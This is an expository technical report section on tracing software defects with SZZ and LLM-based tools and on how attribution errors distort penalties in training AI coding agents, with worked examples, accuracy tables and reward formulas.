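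A language model can read thousands of revert messages cheaply, but it can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort reverts and discarded about half, mostly because the reason was too vague or missing. It required the model to give a defect label three times in a row, which guards against inconsistent answers but not against an error the model makes every time.

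Two models can disagree badly on a similar task. In the report *Why do you fail me, Mr. Bot?* by Ahmed, Waheed and Souati (2025), Llama-3.2-3b and Qwen-2.5 both chose a reason why each of 7,646 agent pull requests had gone unmerged, and they agreed on 44.7%. Many of the disagreements were over a distinction a reward would need, between faulty code and other reasons for not merging. Llama attributed 1,848 requests to failing tests or builds, but Qwen labelled 764 of those "low priority". The instructions told both models to answer "unknown" when the evidence was insufficient. Llama did so for 2,251 requests, of which Qwen labelled 1,714 "low priority". The report is course work and covers unmerged requests, not reverts. One of the models was also very small, so a strong current model might do much better. Still, the result shows why a training system should check a model's labels against answers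 from the developers involved, as Shimagaki and colleagues did with their own labels.

In version A of the payment-retry example, a partner team's change of schedule led to the revert. If the message reads "Partner launch postponed, faster retries not needed yet", a person or a competent model can recognize that the feature wasn't needed and cancel the penalty. But the developer could just as naturally write "Backing this out for now, retries need another look", which sounds like a complaint about the code. Git's standard message gives only a title and a hash. With only that message, the project's history would suggest a one-in-five chance of a fault if the shop resembled Sony and two in three if it resembled Android, and neither estimate would take the partner team's change of schedule into account.

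The programmer who reverts a commit knows why at the time but may have forgotten a month later. A team that wants to train on reverts could require whoever opens one to choose a reason from a short list: faulty, no longer needed, replaced, moved or unsure. Such rules help, but they don't capture every reason. Sony X had a process for documenting reverts carefully, and 107 of its 513 reverts still had no known reason.

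## How does SZZ trace a bug to the commit that introduced it?

A reverting commit usually identifies the commit it undoes, but a bug-fixing commit rarely identifies the one that introduced the bug, so a training system would need SZZ to find it. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005) developed SZZ in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* to study the history of two large open-source projects, Eclipse and Mozilla. It assumes that the lines a fix deletes or rewrites are the faulty ones, and that the last commit to change those lines before the fix introduced the fault.

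### The original algorithm, step by step

In version B of the payment-retry example, a customer reports double charges on day 55. Suppose the shop's bug tracker numbers the report 812, and the programmer who fixes the fault on day 60 writes the commit message "Fixed bug 812: customer charged twice".

SZZ first links bug reports to the commits that fixed them. It searches commit messages for numbers and gives each possible link two scores. The first score, based on the message text, gives one point if the number looks like a bug number, as in "bug 812", and another if the message contains a word such as "fixed" or consists only of numbers. The second score compares the commit with the report and gives one point for each condition met: the report has the status "fixed", its title appears in the message, the commit's author was assigned to the bug, and a changed file is attached to the report.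 SZZ accepts a link that has at least two points on the second score or at least one on each.

These scores exclude messages like "Updated copyrights to 2004", where the year could be mistaken for a bug number. They also exclude some real fixes, such as one whose link scored zero on the second scale because an Eclipse programmer typed 53784 instead of 53284. SZZ never examines these fixes, so it misses the changes that introduced the bugs. Even before applying the score threshold, Śliwerski and colleagues could link only 47% of fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% in Mozilla to any change. Most current bug trackers store such links, according to *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022). For projects with less orderly records, *SZZ Unleashed* (2019) describes a cruder rule that treats every commit with "fix" in its message as a bug fix.

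The second step is to collect the lines that the fix deleted or changed. Suppose the agent had cut the waiting time before a retry from 30 seconds to 5, and the fix restores it:

```diff
 def charge_card(order):
-    reply = provider.charge(order, wait=5)
+    reply = provider.charge(order, wait=30)
     if reply is None:
-        log.info("charging again")
+        log.warning("no reply, charging again")
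         reply = provider.charge(order, wait=30)
     return reply
```

The minus signs mark the two old lines that SZZ will trace. For the third step, it runs git blame on the last version before the fix (the original used an equivalent command from CVS, an older version control program). In simplified form, the output is:

```
day -300  Maria   def charge_card(order):
day    0  agent       reply = provider.charge(order, wait=5)
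day -300  Maria       if reply is None:
day   57  Omar            log.info("charging again")
day -300  Maria           reply = provider.charge(order, wait=30)
day -300  Maria       return reply
```

The candidates are the agent's commit from day 0 and Omar's from day 57. In the last step, SZZ compares their dates with the date of the customer's bug report. Omar's commit came two days after the report, so it can't have introduced the bug. SZZ drops it and correctly returns the agent's commit.

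The original SZZ rule keeps a candidate commit made after the bug report if the commit is itself a bug fix, because a first attempt at a repair may have been incomplete. It also keeps a late candidate that was already in place when someone reported a different bug traced to it. *PR-SZZ* (2022), like other later descriptions, leaves out these exceptions and says that the algorithm rejects every change made after the report. Under the original rule, if Omar's commit had been a failed attempt to stop the double charges, SZZ would have kept it, and Omar would have shared the penalty for a fault he was trying to repair. An agent that mostly fixes bugs would often risk this penalty.

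Davies, Roper and Wood point out in *Comparing text-based and dependence-based approaches for determining the origins of bugs* that the original SZZ paper did not check whether the commits it identified had caused the bugs. The original paper did find that these commits were large, touching an average of 7.5 files in Eclipse, against 2.6 for the others. Large changes may well contain more bugs, but they also leave more lines for a later fix to touch, so part of the difference could come from the method.

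### Harmless edits between the fault and the fix

Git blame shows only the last commit to touch a line, so a colleague's later, harmless edit can hide the agent's faulty commit. The colleague's commit then gets the penalty that the agent's commit should have received.

*Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes* (Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2006) proposed AG-SZZ, a variant that ignores changes to comments, blank lines and formatting. To trace a line back past such changes, AG-SZZ uses an annotation graph, which links each line in every version to the older lines it developed from. It follows these links backward until it reaches a commit that changed the line's content. The graph is approximate because it links every old line in an edited block to every new one. A later variant, DJ-SZZ, matches individual lines more closely and skips edits to Java code that don't affect what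 the program does.

Kim and colleagues also discarded fixes that touched unusually many files. Most of these fixes were renamings. On two Java projects, their automatic steps rejected 36% to 48% of the changes that the original algorithm had identified. They call these changes false positives, but they measured them against AG-SZZ's own output. The percentages therefore measure how much the results changed, and only indirectly how much they improved.

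Other commits only reorganize the history, for example by merging branches. AG-SZZ could stop at such a commit because its graph had no connections across it. If a release manager merged the agent's branch, the penalty could then go to the merge. *A Framework for Evaluating the Results of the SZZ Approach* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) describes MA-SZZ, which adds the missing connections so that the trace continues to the commit that wrote the line.

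Refactoring is harder to skip because it changes the code's text without changing its behaviour. If a colleague renames "reply" to "response", every line that uses the variable looks new. RA-SZZ runs a refactoring detector and excludes the refactorings it finds from the candidates. Its detectors work only on Java, so *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) could not apply RA-SZZ to the Linux kernel, which is written in C. It would not work on the shop's Python code either.

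Every such filter can also remove the commit that introduced the bug. For instance, an agent might use the wrong name in one place while renaming variables. If the detector classifies the whole commit as refactoring, SZZ won't trace the bug to it.

Some intermediate edits can't be filtered out. In an Eclipse case that Davies and colleagues describe, a line could fail on a missing value from the first version of its file. Version 1.8 changed the form in which the line returned its result, and tracing stopped there even though the change had nothing to do with the bug. The edit changed the program's behaviour, so a rule that ignored edits of this kind would miss the real causes of other bugs.

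Lyu and colleagues propose TC-SZZ, which repeats git blame on a line until it reaches the line's first version and returns every commit along the way. In their example, it returns five commits, only one of which introduced the bug, so a reward that penalized all five would wrongly penalize four.

### One candidate or several

A fix often leads back to several commits. Two SZZ variants by Davies and colleagues keep only one of them. R-SZZ chooses the most recent, and L-SZZ chooses the one that changed the most lines. This reduces undeserved penalties, but the choice can be wrong. The fix for one Eclipse bug deleted or changed 34 lines that were last modified in six different versions of the file. Version 1.33 had introduced the bug and accounted for 27 of those lines. Version 1.53 was the most recent and accounted for three, so R-SZZ would have chosen it instead of version 1.33.

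L-SZZ has a drawback for training agents because some of them, such as Claude Code in Kraishan's data, submit much larger changes than people do. If an agent's large commit and a person's small one were both candidates, L-SZZ would usually choose the agent's, regardless of who introduced the bug.

Sometimes two commits together produce a fault. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of small artificial histories for testing SZZ tools, includes a condition whose two halves are both wrong and come from different commits. A single fix repairs both halves, but git blame returns only the last commit to touch the line, so it misses the earlier one. Tracking each word and symbol separately finds both commits. However, that method has nothing to trace when a fix only inserts a symbol, as in a change from "return locked" to "return !locked", where the exclamation mark means "not".

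Security researchers use SZZ to find which released versions of a program contain a vulnerability. V-SZZ takes the commit that introduced the vulnerability and finds the releases made from then until the fix, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*. Public databases often list the affected versions incorrectly, but reliable version information could serve as a check on SZZ before an agent is penalized. If a release from before the agent's commit already had the same vulnerability, the agent did not introduce it.

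### When the fix and the fault share no lines

The programmer on day 60 could have repaired the double charges differently, by keeping the five-second wait and asking the provider whether the first charge had gone through:

```diff
     if reply is None:
+        if provider.was_charged(order):
+            return provider.receipt(order)
         log.info("charging again")
```

This fix deletes no lines, so SZZ has no old line to trace and returns no commit. The agent is not penalized for its change, although the fault and the harm to the customer are the same as before. The agent's reward therefore depends on how someone else wrote the fix.

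Fixes that only add lines are common. Linux developers routinely add a "Fixes:" line that identifies the commit that introduced the bug. Lyu and colleagues collected 76,046 fixes with these annotations, about 17.5% of which only added lines. They cite an earlier study of 14 Apache projects that found a median of 7.6%. Among the 1,542 vulnerability patches that Chen and colleagues examined, the share was 21%. Higo and colleagues tested four SZZ tools in nine configurations on 14 histories with such fixes, and none returned any commit.

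These misses are systematic, because a fix that only adds lines often supplies something the author forgot, such as a check for a missing value. A reward based on SZZ would therefore penalize an agent less reliably for leaving out a necessary check than for writing a wrong one. A variant called A-SZZ traces all the existing lines in the block of code around the addition. If the block is the whole payment function, A-SZZ finds the agent's commit, but it also flags commits by Maria, who wrote most of the function.

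In the opposite case, the bug-introducing commit only deletes lines. If the agent had removed a line that stopped the function from charging an order twice, the faulty commit would have left no lines of its own for git blame to find, and SZZ would have missed it. This is rare in Linux, where 585 of 79,649 bug-introducing commits (0.7%) added no lines. Researchers call a commit a "ghost commit" when SZZ can't connect it because the fix only adds lines, the cause only deletes them, or a filter removes every candidate.

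The fix may also change lines of real code that didn't cause the bug. Suppose the agent causes the bug by shortening the waiting time in a settings file, and the programmer fixes it by rewriting Maria's retry line. SZZ then returns Maria's commit from day −300, and she gets the penalty instead of the agent.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar case in Linux. A commit changed a constant that several files used, so each file needed a unit conversion, but the commit's author overlooked one. The later fix added the conversion to that file, which the faulty commit had never touched.

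In *AGENTSZZ*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that, excluding ghost commits, the SZZ tools in their study missed the commit that introduced the bug for 17,552 Linux fixes. In about 18% of these cases, that commit was further back in the history of the lines that the fix changed. In about half, it was in the same file but not in the history of those lines, and in 31% it was in another file. The cases in another file make up 7.2% of all the fixes, and fixes that only add lines make up another 17.5%. The paper concludes that methods based on git blame can't find the commit for nearly a quarter of the fixes. Its own method has a language model search the repository instead.

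### Fixes that contain more than the repair

Programmers often tidy up nearby code while fixing a bug, and SZZ can't separate those edits from the repair. Davies and colleagues give an example from the text editor jEdit, where pressing "n" in the file browser opened a new file when only Ctrl+n should have done so. The fix changed ten existing lines, but most of the edits removed unnecessary brackets or made a type more general. Tracing all ten lines led to nine commits, only one of which had introduced the bug. Penalizing all nine equally would punish eight commits that didn't introduce it.

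The researchers had already excluded changes to comments, spacing and import statements (lines that load other code), so AG-SZZ's filters would not have solved this problem. Results can be worse without this exclusion. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a fix that deletes an import statement along with the faulty code. SZZ may then identify the commit that added the import as the source of the bug.

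When a repair is large, SZZ can trace the bug to changes in many files. Davies and colleagues traced 100 Eclipse bugs by hand and were able to classify 281 changes to individual files. In 95 of these, the file had never contained the bug, and programmers had edited it as a consequence of the repair or for an unrelated reason. These 95 edits produced 130 of the 220 false positives in the Eclipse sample.

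Even when a fix is tangled, the faulty commit is often among the candidates, so the main harm is that innocent authors are penalized too. A training system could reduce this harm by dividing one penalty among all the candidates, but in the jEdit case the faulty commit would then receive only a ninth of the full penalty.

### Bugs with no guilty commit

Some bugs don't come from any change to the project's code. In the shop, the provider might move to a slower payment system on day 50. If the provider had promised in its documentation to answer within three seconds, waiting five seconds was reasonable when the agent wrote the code. The fix would still replace the agent's line, so SZZ would return the agent's commit.

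Researchers call such bugs extrinsic, because their cause lies outside the project's own code, for example in an outside service or a changed requirement. Rodríguez-Pérez, Serebrenik and colleagues classified bugs by hand and collected a separate set that no change in the source code had introduced. Any commit that SZZ returns for these bugs is therefore wrong. Git blame can't distinguish them from other bugs, because its output would be the same if the provider had always been slow and the agent had ignored the provider's documentation. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare the code with what the provider promised at the time.

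An agent can also be penalized for correct code when a bug report doesn't describe a bug. Suppose a customer files a "bug" asking the shop to wait longer before retrying, because the repeated bank notifications annoy her. A programmer changes "wait=5" to "wait=10" and closes the report. SZZ would treat this change as a bug fix, and the agent that wrote "wait=5" would receive a penalty even though the function did what the shop wanted.

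*On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs* (2018) checked 6,537 issues labeled "bug" or "defect" from eight projects and found that only 5,034 (77%) were real bug reports. Lyu and colleagues cite a study by Herbold and others in which half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes were not, largely because developers had mislabeled improvement requests. Better tracing can't correct these errors because they occur before SZZ examines any code. A training system would have to check that the report describes a fault before using SZZ to assign a penalty.

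## How accurate is defect attribution, and what do its errors do to a reward?

To measure how often SZZ is right, researchers need bug fixes whose bug-introducing commits are already known. Developers identified most of these commits, and researchers have also built artificial histories in which they planted the bugs themselves.

### Where the right answers come from

For *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021), Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues collected 1,930 bug fixes from open-source projects. They searched for commit messages in which a developer named the commit that had introduced the bug, then checked the matches by hand. These developers knew the code better than an outside researcher would. But a developer can only name the commit after finding it, so bugs that are hard to trace are probably rarer in this set than in real projects. The set also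 includes only a few fixes from each project.

The "Fixes:" lines of the Linux kernel give a much larger sample. Kernel developers began adding them in October 2013 and have added 11,000 to 13,000 a year since 2019, according to Lyu and colleagues. Reviewers see each line along with the rest of the patch. The drawback is that the lines all come from one project, written in C by people with unusually strict habits.

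Developers also make mistakes when they identify the commit that introduced a bug. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code three times on each of 79 Java fixes from the 2021 set, then examined the 22 cases where at least one answer differed from the developer's. Claude Code was wrong in six of them and the developer in seven. One developer fixed Android code but named a commit that changed only the iOS version, when the bug came from the commit just before it.

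The other nine cases had more than one defensible answer. In four of them, an early commit contained a hidden flaw and a later commit exposed it, as in version B of the payment-retry example. Maria's line had always sent a second charge without checking whether the first had gone through. This did no harm while the function waited 30 seconds, but the agent exposed the flaw by shortening the wait to five. Kondo and colleagues found that the code in their four cases passed a test before the later commit and failed it afterward. By that standard, the agent introduced the bug. The instructions for AgentSZZ, Lyu and colleagues' language-model method, exclude commits that merely expose an existing bug, so it would trace the bug to Maria's commit. The test-based rule seems better for training, because the agent could have read Maria's line before it shortened the wait.

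Artificial histories avoid such disputes because the correct answer is decided in advance. Higo and colleagues generated 279 of them, each to test a particular condition, such as a renamed file or a merge. The tool PyDriller gave the right answer in 161. A rule that always names the second commit in the history was right in 160, including 97 that PyDriller also got right. As Higo and colleagues point out, the totals therefore don't measure accuracy in real projects, but individual results can show why a tool fails. For example, SZZ Unleashed passed 156 histories when it ran git blame once per line, and only 28 when it went two steps further back. The deeper search raised recall from 0.669 to 0.771, but it also named many commits that had not introduced the defect.

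Nearly all of these tests start with a genuine bug fix whose bug-introducing commit is known. They don't measure how well SZZ identifies bug fixes, and they exclude bugs that no commit in the project caused. SZZ should therefore be less accurate in a training system than in these tests.

### Scores of the rule-based versions

Precision is the share of the commits named by a method that really introduced the bug. Recall is the share of all bug-introducing commits that the method finds. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number, which is high only if both are:

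$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The Linux figures below come from the AgentSZZ paper, which used 1,500 fixes, and the Java figures from Kondo and colleagues' 79 fixes.

| Method | Linux precision | Linux recall | Linux F1 | Java precision | Java recall | Java F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| AG-SZZ | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
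| MA-SZZ | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| RA-SZZ | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| R-SZZ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| L-SZZ | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

On the Java fixes, the original algorithm correctly identified 52 bug-introducing commits and wrongly flagged 134 others, so a reward based on it would impose about two and a half wrong penalties for each correct one. The variants that skip harmless edits (AG-, MA- and RA-SZZ) did no better than the original in either test. Keeping only the most recent candidate, as R-SZZ does, helped more. It reduced the wrongly flagged commits from 134 to 32 but also dropped 15 of the 52 correct ones.

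Published precision figures for the same tool can differ widely. On 75 Java fixes from the 2021 set, Lyu and colleagues report a precision of 0.285 for the original algorithm. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, report 0.48, although both papers give a recall of 0.68. Much of the gap probably comes from how they average. Risse and Böhme calculate precision for each fix and take the mean, so a fix traced only to innocent commits lowers the average by the same amount whether there are 20 of them or one. Lyu and colleagues pool the named commits from all the fixes. The pooled figure is the relevant one for a reward, because each innocent commit named would lead to a penalty.

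### Methods that use language models

*LLM4SZZ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model before and after git blame. The model first selects the statements around the fix that look responsible for the bug, and git blame traces them to candidate commits. The model then compares the code before and after each candidate to judge whether that commit introduced the bug. On the 1,500 Linux fixes, LLM4SZZ reached a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.55, at a cost of about $0.003 per fix. When Risse and Böhme replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, F1 on 200 Linux fixes rose only from 0.64 to 0.65, probably because the model can still choose only among the commits that git blame finds.

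AgentSZZ gives the model more freedom by letting it combine several tools over up to 15 turns. The model can inspect a commit, run git blame, follow a function's history, search for commits that added or removed a piece of text, and search the code as it stood at an earlier date. With GPT-5-mini, AgentSZZ reached a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.71 on the Linux fixes. It cost about $0.009 per fix across all 2,095 fixes in its test.

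Risse and Böhme's SZZ-Agent first asks a model to choose among the git blame candidates. If the model rejects them all, it reads the changed files from halfway through their history and decides whether the bug was already there. Each answer halves the range of possible commits, and once few enough remain, the model picks one. A simpler version, Simple-SZZ-Agent, worked at least as well. It gives the model every past commit that touched the repaired files and lets it search them for short strings. On 100 recent Linux fixes, its F1 with Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.82 at $0.38 per fix, compared with 0.81 at $0.67 for SZZ-Agent. With a cheap open model, its F1 was 0.79 at $0.04 per fix.

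*AgenticSZZ* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,272 bug-introducing commits from Linux, GitHub and Apache projects. Git blame found 57% of them directly, another 28% were elsewhere in the history, and in 14% of cases the fix had no old lines to trace. The tool therefore builds a graph that links commits by date and by the files and functions they share, which a model then explores. Its F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.79 across datasets. It may be expensive, since Kondo and colleagues dropped it from their comparison after runs on two of the first three fixes reached a limit of $5 per run.

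Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code only the repository, the fix and a plain request to find the commit that introduced the bug. In about 80% of runs, it read the commit history first, then opened commits that looked relevant. Only 1.3% of its Git commands were git blame. The comparison below is the fairest available because all five methods used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the same 79 Java fixes.

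| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4SZZ | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.61 | $0.09 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.69 | $0.14 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 | $0.45 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | $0.27 |
| Claude Code | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | $0.17 |

Kondo and colleagues corrected four wrong developer labels and dropped the disputed or unresolvable cases, which left 67 fixes. On these, Claude Code had an F1 of 0.94, and the runner-up, Simple-SZZ-Agent, had 0.83. The 0.94 probably overstates Claude Code's accuracy in ordinary use, because all the dropped cases came from the 22 in which at least one of its answers had differed from the developer's. Where the answers matched, the researchers checked the commit that the developer had named but no others, so they may have missed ambiguous cases there. Claude Code's accuracy on fixes like these probably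 lies between the two figures.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

Most of these fixes have been public for years, and their commit messages name the commit that introduced the bug, so a model may have learned the answers in training. Risse and Böhme tested this on Linux fixes published between September 2025 and January 2026, after Claude Opus 4.5's training data ended. SZZ-Agent's F1 was 0.81 on these fixes and 0.77 on older ones, so memorized answers do not explain its results. LLM4SZZ scored 0.62 on the recent fixes and 0.64 on the older ones. The training data may still have included the bug-introducing commits, but nobody had yet identified them as the source of those bugs.

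There is less evidence that the other methods' scores are free of leaked answers. Lyu and colleagues removed the answers from the messages that AgentSZZ received, but did not test whether the model had already learned them in training. AgenticSZZ's scores come from the same older datasets. Kondo and colleagues blocked Claude Code's internet access and deleted everything in the repository that came after the fix. They also found clues besides the commit's hash, such as its author or date, in 32 of the 79 fix messages and removed them. They acknowledge that Claude Code's training data could still have included some of the bugs.

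The models' confidence ratings are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In a sample of 50 AgentSZZ errors, 40 came with a high confidence rating. Agreement between repeated runs looks more useful. All three Claude Code runs gave the same answer for 68 of the 79 fixes, and that answer matched the developer's label in 57 of those 68 (84%). For the other 11 fixes, the published totals imply that only nine of 33 runs matched. Three runs cost about $0.50 per fix, so a training system could afford to run all three and apply a penalty only when they agree.

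### The effect of random errors

Suppose a method flags some commits as bug-introducing and each flag brings a reward of −1. Let $a$ be the false-alarm rate, the chance that a sound commit gets a flag, and $b$ the miss rate, the chance that a faulty commit gets none. Consider a kind of change that is faulty with probability $p$. A faulty change gets a flag with probability $1-b$ and a sound one with probability $a$, so the expected flag is

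$$E[F] = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every kind of change, and $a + b$ is less than 1, then a higher $p$ always means a higher expected penalty. This keeps the ranking of changes correct even though many individual penalties are wrong. In the policy gradient, the baseline cancels the constant $a$, so on average the update points in the same direction as it would with perfect labels but is scaled by $1-a-b$.

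If 1,000 of 10,000 commits are faulty, a method with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.7 flags 700 of the faulty commits and misses 300, so $b$ is 30%. Since half of its flags are wrong, it also flags 700 of the 9,000 sound commits, so $a$ is about 7.8%. The factor is then 1 − 0.078 − 0.30, or 0.62. A habit that produces faulty code 5% of the time is penalized 10.9% of the time, and one that does so 20% of the time is penalized 20.2% of the time. Training would still favor the safer habit, but a fourfold difference in fault rates would become a less than twofold difference in penalty rates.

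Weaker differences take more data to detect. The number of changes needed to tell two habits apart grows with the variance of the flags and falls with the square of the difference between their average flags. Relative to perfect labels, it increases by roughly

$$M = \frac{f(1-f)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,(1-a-b)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the overall share of faulty changes (here 10%) and $f$ is the share flagged. The table applies this to the measured scores on Java fixes, assuming that each faulty commit leads to one fix and that no two false alarms hit the same commit.

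| Method | False alarms $a$ | Misses $b$ | Factor $1-a-b$ | Data needed, $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 7.8% | 30% | 0.62 | 3.5 times |
| Original SZZ | 18.8% | 34% | 0.47 | 9.0 times |
| R-SZZ | 4.5% | 53% | 0.42 | 4.9 times |
| Claude Code, developers' labels | 2.6% | 22% | 0.75 | 1.8 times |
| Claude Code, corrected labels | 0.7% | 6% | 0.93 | 1.2 times |

R-SZZ has a smaller factor than the original SZZ algorithm but requires only about half as much data. When nine in ten commits are sound, avoiding false alarms justifies missing many defective commits.

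These figures assume that the system knows which commits are bug fixes. Herbold and others found that half of the commits SZZ treated as fixes were not fixes, and Lyu and colleagues add that SZZ also missed about a fifth of the real ones. If Claude Code started from such a list and named a commit for every entry, its false-alarm rate would rise from 2.6% to about 11% and its miss rate from 22% to 38%. The factor would fall from 0.75 to 0.51, and training would need about six times as much data as with perfect labels. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because Claude Code can answer that no commit is to blame. Even so, a team that already uses a good tracing method would probably gain more from checking which reports describe real bugs than from improving its tracing further.

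### Errors that fall more heavily on some work

The ranking is only safe if the error rates are the same for all kinds of change, and the evidence shows that they are not. For a kind of change $x$, the expected flag is really

$$E[F \mid x] = a(x) + \bigl(1 - a(x) - b(x)\bigr)\,p(x)$$

and two kinds of work with equally good code can receive different penalties.

Attribution is less accurate when the fix does not change the same function as the bug-introducing commit. Risse and Böhme found that Simple-SZZ-Agent's F1 on Linux was 0.89 when both commits changed the same function and 0.75 when they did not. On Apache projects, the scores were 0.76 and 0.47. Simple-SZZ-Agent searches only the files that the fix changed, so it cannot find the bug-introducing commit when the two commits have no file in common. AgentSZZ can search other files, but Lyu and colleagues report that its recall for such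 bugs is only 43% on Linux, 24% on GitHub projects and 19% on Apache projects.

Uneven recall can make a reward favor riskier edits over safer ones. Suppose an agent often changes constants that many files share, that 15% of these changes are faulty, and that the fault always appears in another file. Its edits inside single functions are faulty only 10% of the time. On Linux, AgentSZZ's recall is 43% for bugs that appear in other files and 71% overall. If the first figure applies to the constant changes, the second applies to the local edits, and both have a 2% false-alarm rate, the reward would penalize 8.1% of the constant changes and 8.9% of the local edits. Training would then push the agent toward changing shared constants, even though those changes are faulty more often.

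Attribution accuracy also depends on how programmers write their fixes, which varies by project. Plain git blame can't trace fixes that only add lines, which are more common in Linux than in Apache projects. AgentSZZ found 64% of the bug-introducing commits behind such fixes on Linux. Apache fixes more often repair bugs that several commits introduced together, but AgentSZZ usually names only one commit, and its recall there was 0.45. An agent that works mainly on Apache projects would therefore miss more of the penalties it should receive than one that works on Linux.

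Defect attribution appears to be less accurate in files with long histories. In Risse and Böhme's test on 100 recent Linux fixes, Simple-SZZ-Agent's F1 stayed above 0.80 when the repaired files had up to 1,000 past commits, and fell to 0.72 when they had more. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few fixes, but a drop is plausible because a longer history contains more commits that could have introduced the defect.

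The size of the accused commit should matter too, but the datasets of developer-labelled fixes can't show how much. They record which commits introduced bugs, not how many sound commits of each size a method would wrongly flag. A simple model gives an idea. If an unrelated fix later changes any given line with probability $q$, and SZZ flags every commit whose lines the fix changed, then a sound commit with $n$ lines gets a flag with probability

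$$a(n) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 0.05%, a sound change of 52 lines, the median for humans in Kraishan's data, would be falsely flagged 2.6% of the time. At 495 lines, the median for Claude Code in the same data, that rate would be 22%. The real increase is probably less steep because fixes often change neighboring lines together. A large change may also do more useful work, but a reward that subtracts one point per flagged change doesn't account for that.

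If a team knew the error rates for each kind of work, it could correct the reward:

$$r = -\,\frac{F - a(x)}{1 - a(x) - b(x)}$$

On average this equals $-p(x)$, the reward that perfect labels would give. With the rates from the worked example, a flagged change would receive −1.48 and an unflagged one +0.13. To estimate $a(x)$, a team can check a sample of flagged commits by hand and compare the number of false alarms with the number of sound commits of that kind. Estimating $b(x)$ takes more work because someone has to trace a sample of fixes independently and see which bug-introducing commits the method missed. For rare kinds of work, such as changes to shared constants, the sample may be too small for a usable estimate.

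## How long must one wait, and what does the absence of a revert or bug show?

Even a perfect version of SZZ can trace only the bugs that somebody has found and fixed. The longer bugs usually take to surface, the less we can infer about the code from a month in which none are found.

### Measured delays

Researchers in just-in-time defect prediction face the same wait. They estimate the probability that a new commit introduces a bug, using models trained on older commits whose outcomes they think they know. They call the delay before a commit's true label arrives verification latency. *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, reports delays of up to 4,210 days, or eleven and a half years, in ten GitHub projects. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes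 their finding that the medians were typically close to 90 days or lower, and their advice to wait 90 days before labelling a commit as clean.

In a project where the median time to discover a faulty commit is 90 days, a 90-day wait labels as clean half of the faulty commits that are eventually discovered. A longer wait would reduce these errors, but the project and its typical mistakes change in the meantime, so the labels would be more out of date. According to *IRJIT* (2022), researchers usually relabel a "clean" commit if a defect turns up after the waiting period.

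The Linux kernel provides much larger samples. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026), a post on an investor's blog, uses developers' "Fixes:" lines to match faults with their fixes. Across 123,696 usable pairs, the median gap was 0.7 years and the average was 2.1 years. One leak in the networking code lasted 19 years, and reproducing it took about 20 minutes of running a particular test in a loop. Only 28% of the commits that mention a fix have a "Fixes:" line, and Qu suspects that these commits describe more serious bugs than the rest.

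Qu's data contain only bugs that somebody found. In *Faults in Linux 2.6*, Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014) could also detect faults that no developer had noticed, because they ran the same automatic checkers over every version of Linux 2.6 (2003 to 2011). The faults had a median life of 1.3 to 2.2 years, depending on how the researchers treated those already present in the first version. The checkers recognise only about a dozen kinds of fault, such as using memory after freeing it.

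Security faults last even longer. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack et al., 2022) estimated the lifetimes of 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The median lifetime ranged from 585 days in the Chromium browser to 3,236 days in the network tool tcpdump.

| Source | Cases | Median time | Long delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabral and colleagues | Faulty commits in ten GitHub projects | Typically close to 90 days or lower | Longest 11.5 years |
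| Qu | Kernel bugs with a "Fixes:" line | 0.7 years | 13.5% over 5 years, 4.2% over 10 |
| Palix and colleagues | Kernel faults that a checker can find | 1.3–2.2 years | About 20% over 3 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Vulnerabilities in 11 projects | 3.0 years | About 6% over 11.5 years |

The tracing method also affects the measured delay. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested an older method that, like R-SZZ, picks the most recent commit returned by git blame as the origin of a vulnerability. On 1,171 vulnerabilities with a known origin, it underestimated the average lifetime by 347 days, compared with a true average of 1,248 days. A team that used R-SZZ to measure its own delays would probably stop waiting too early.

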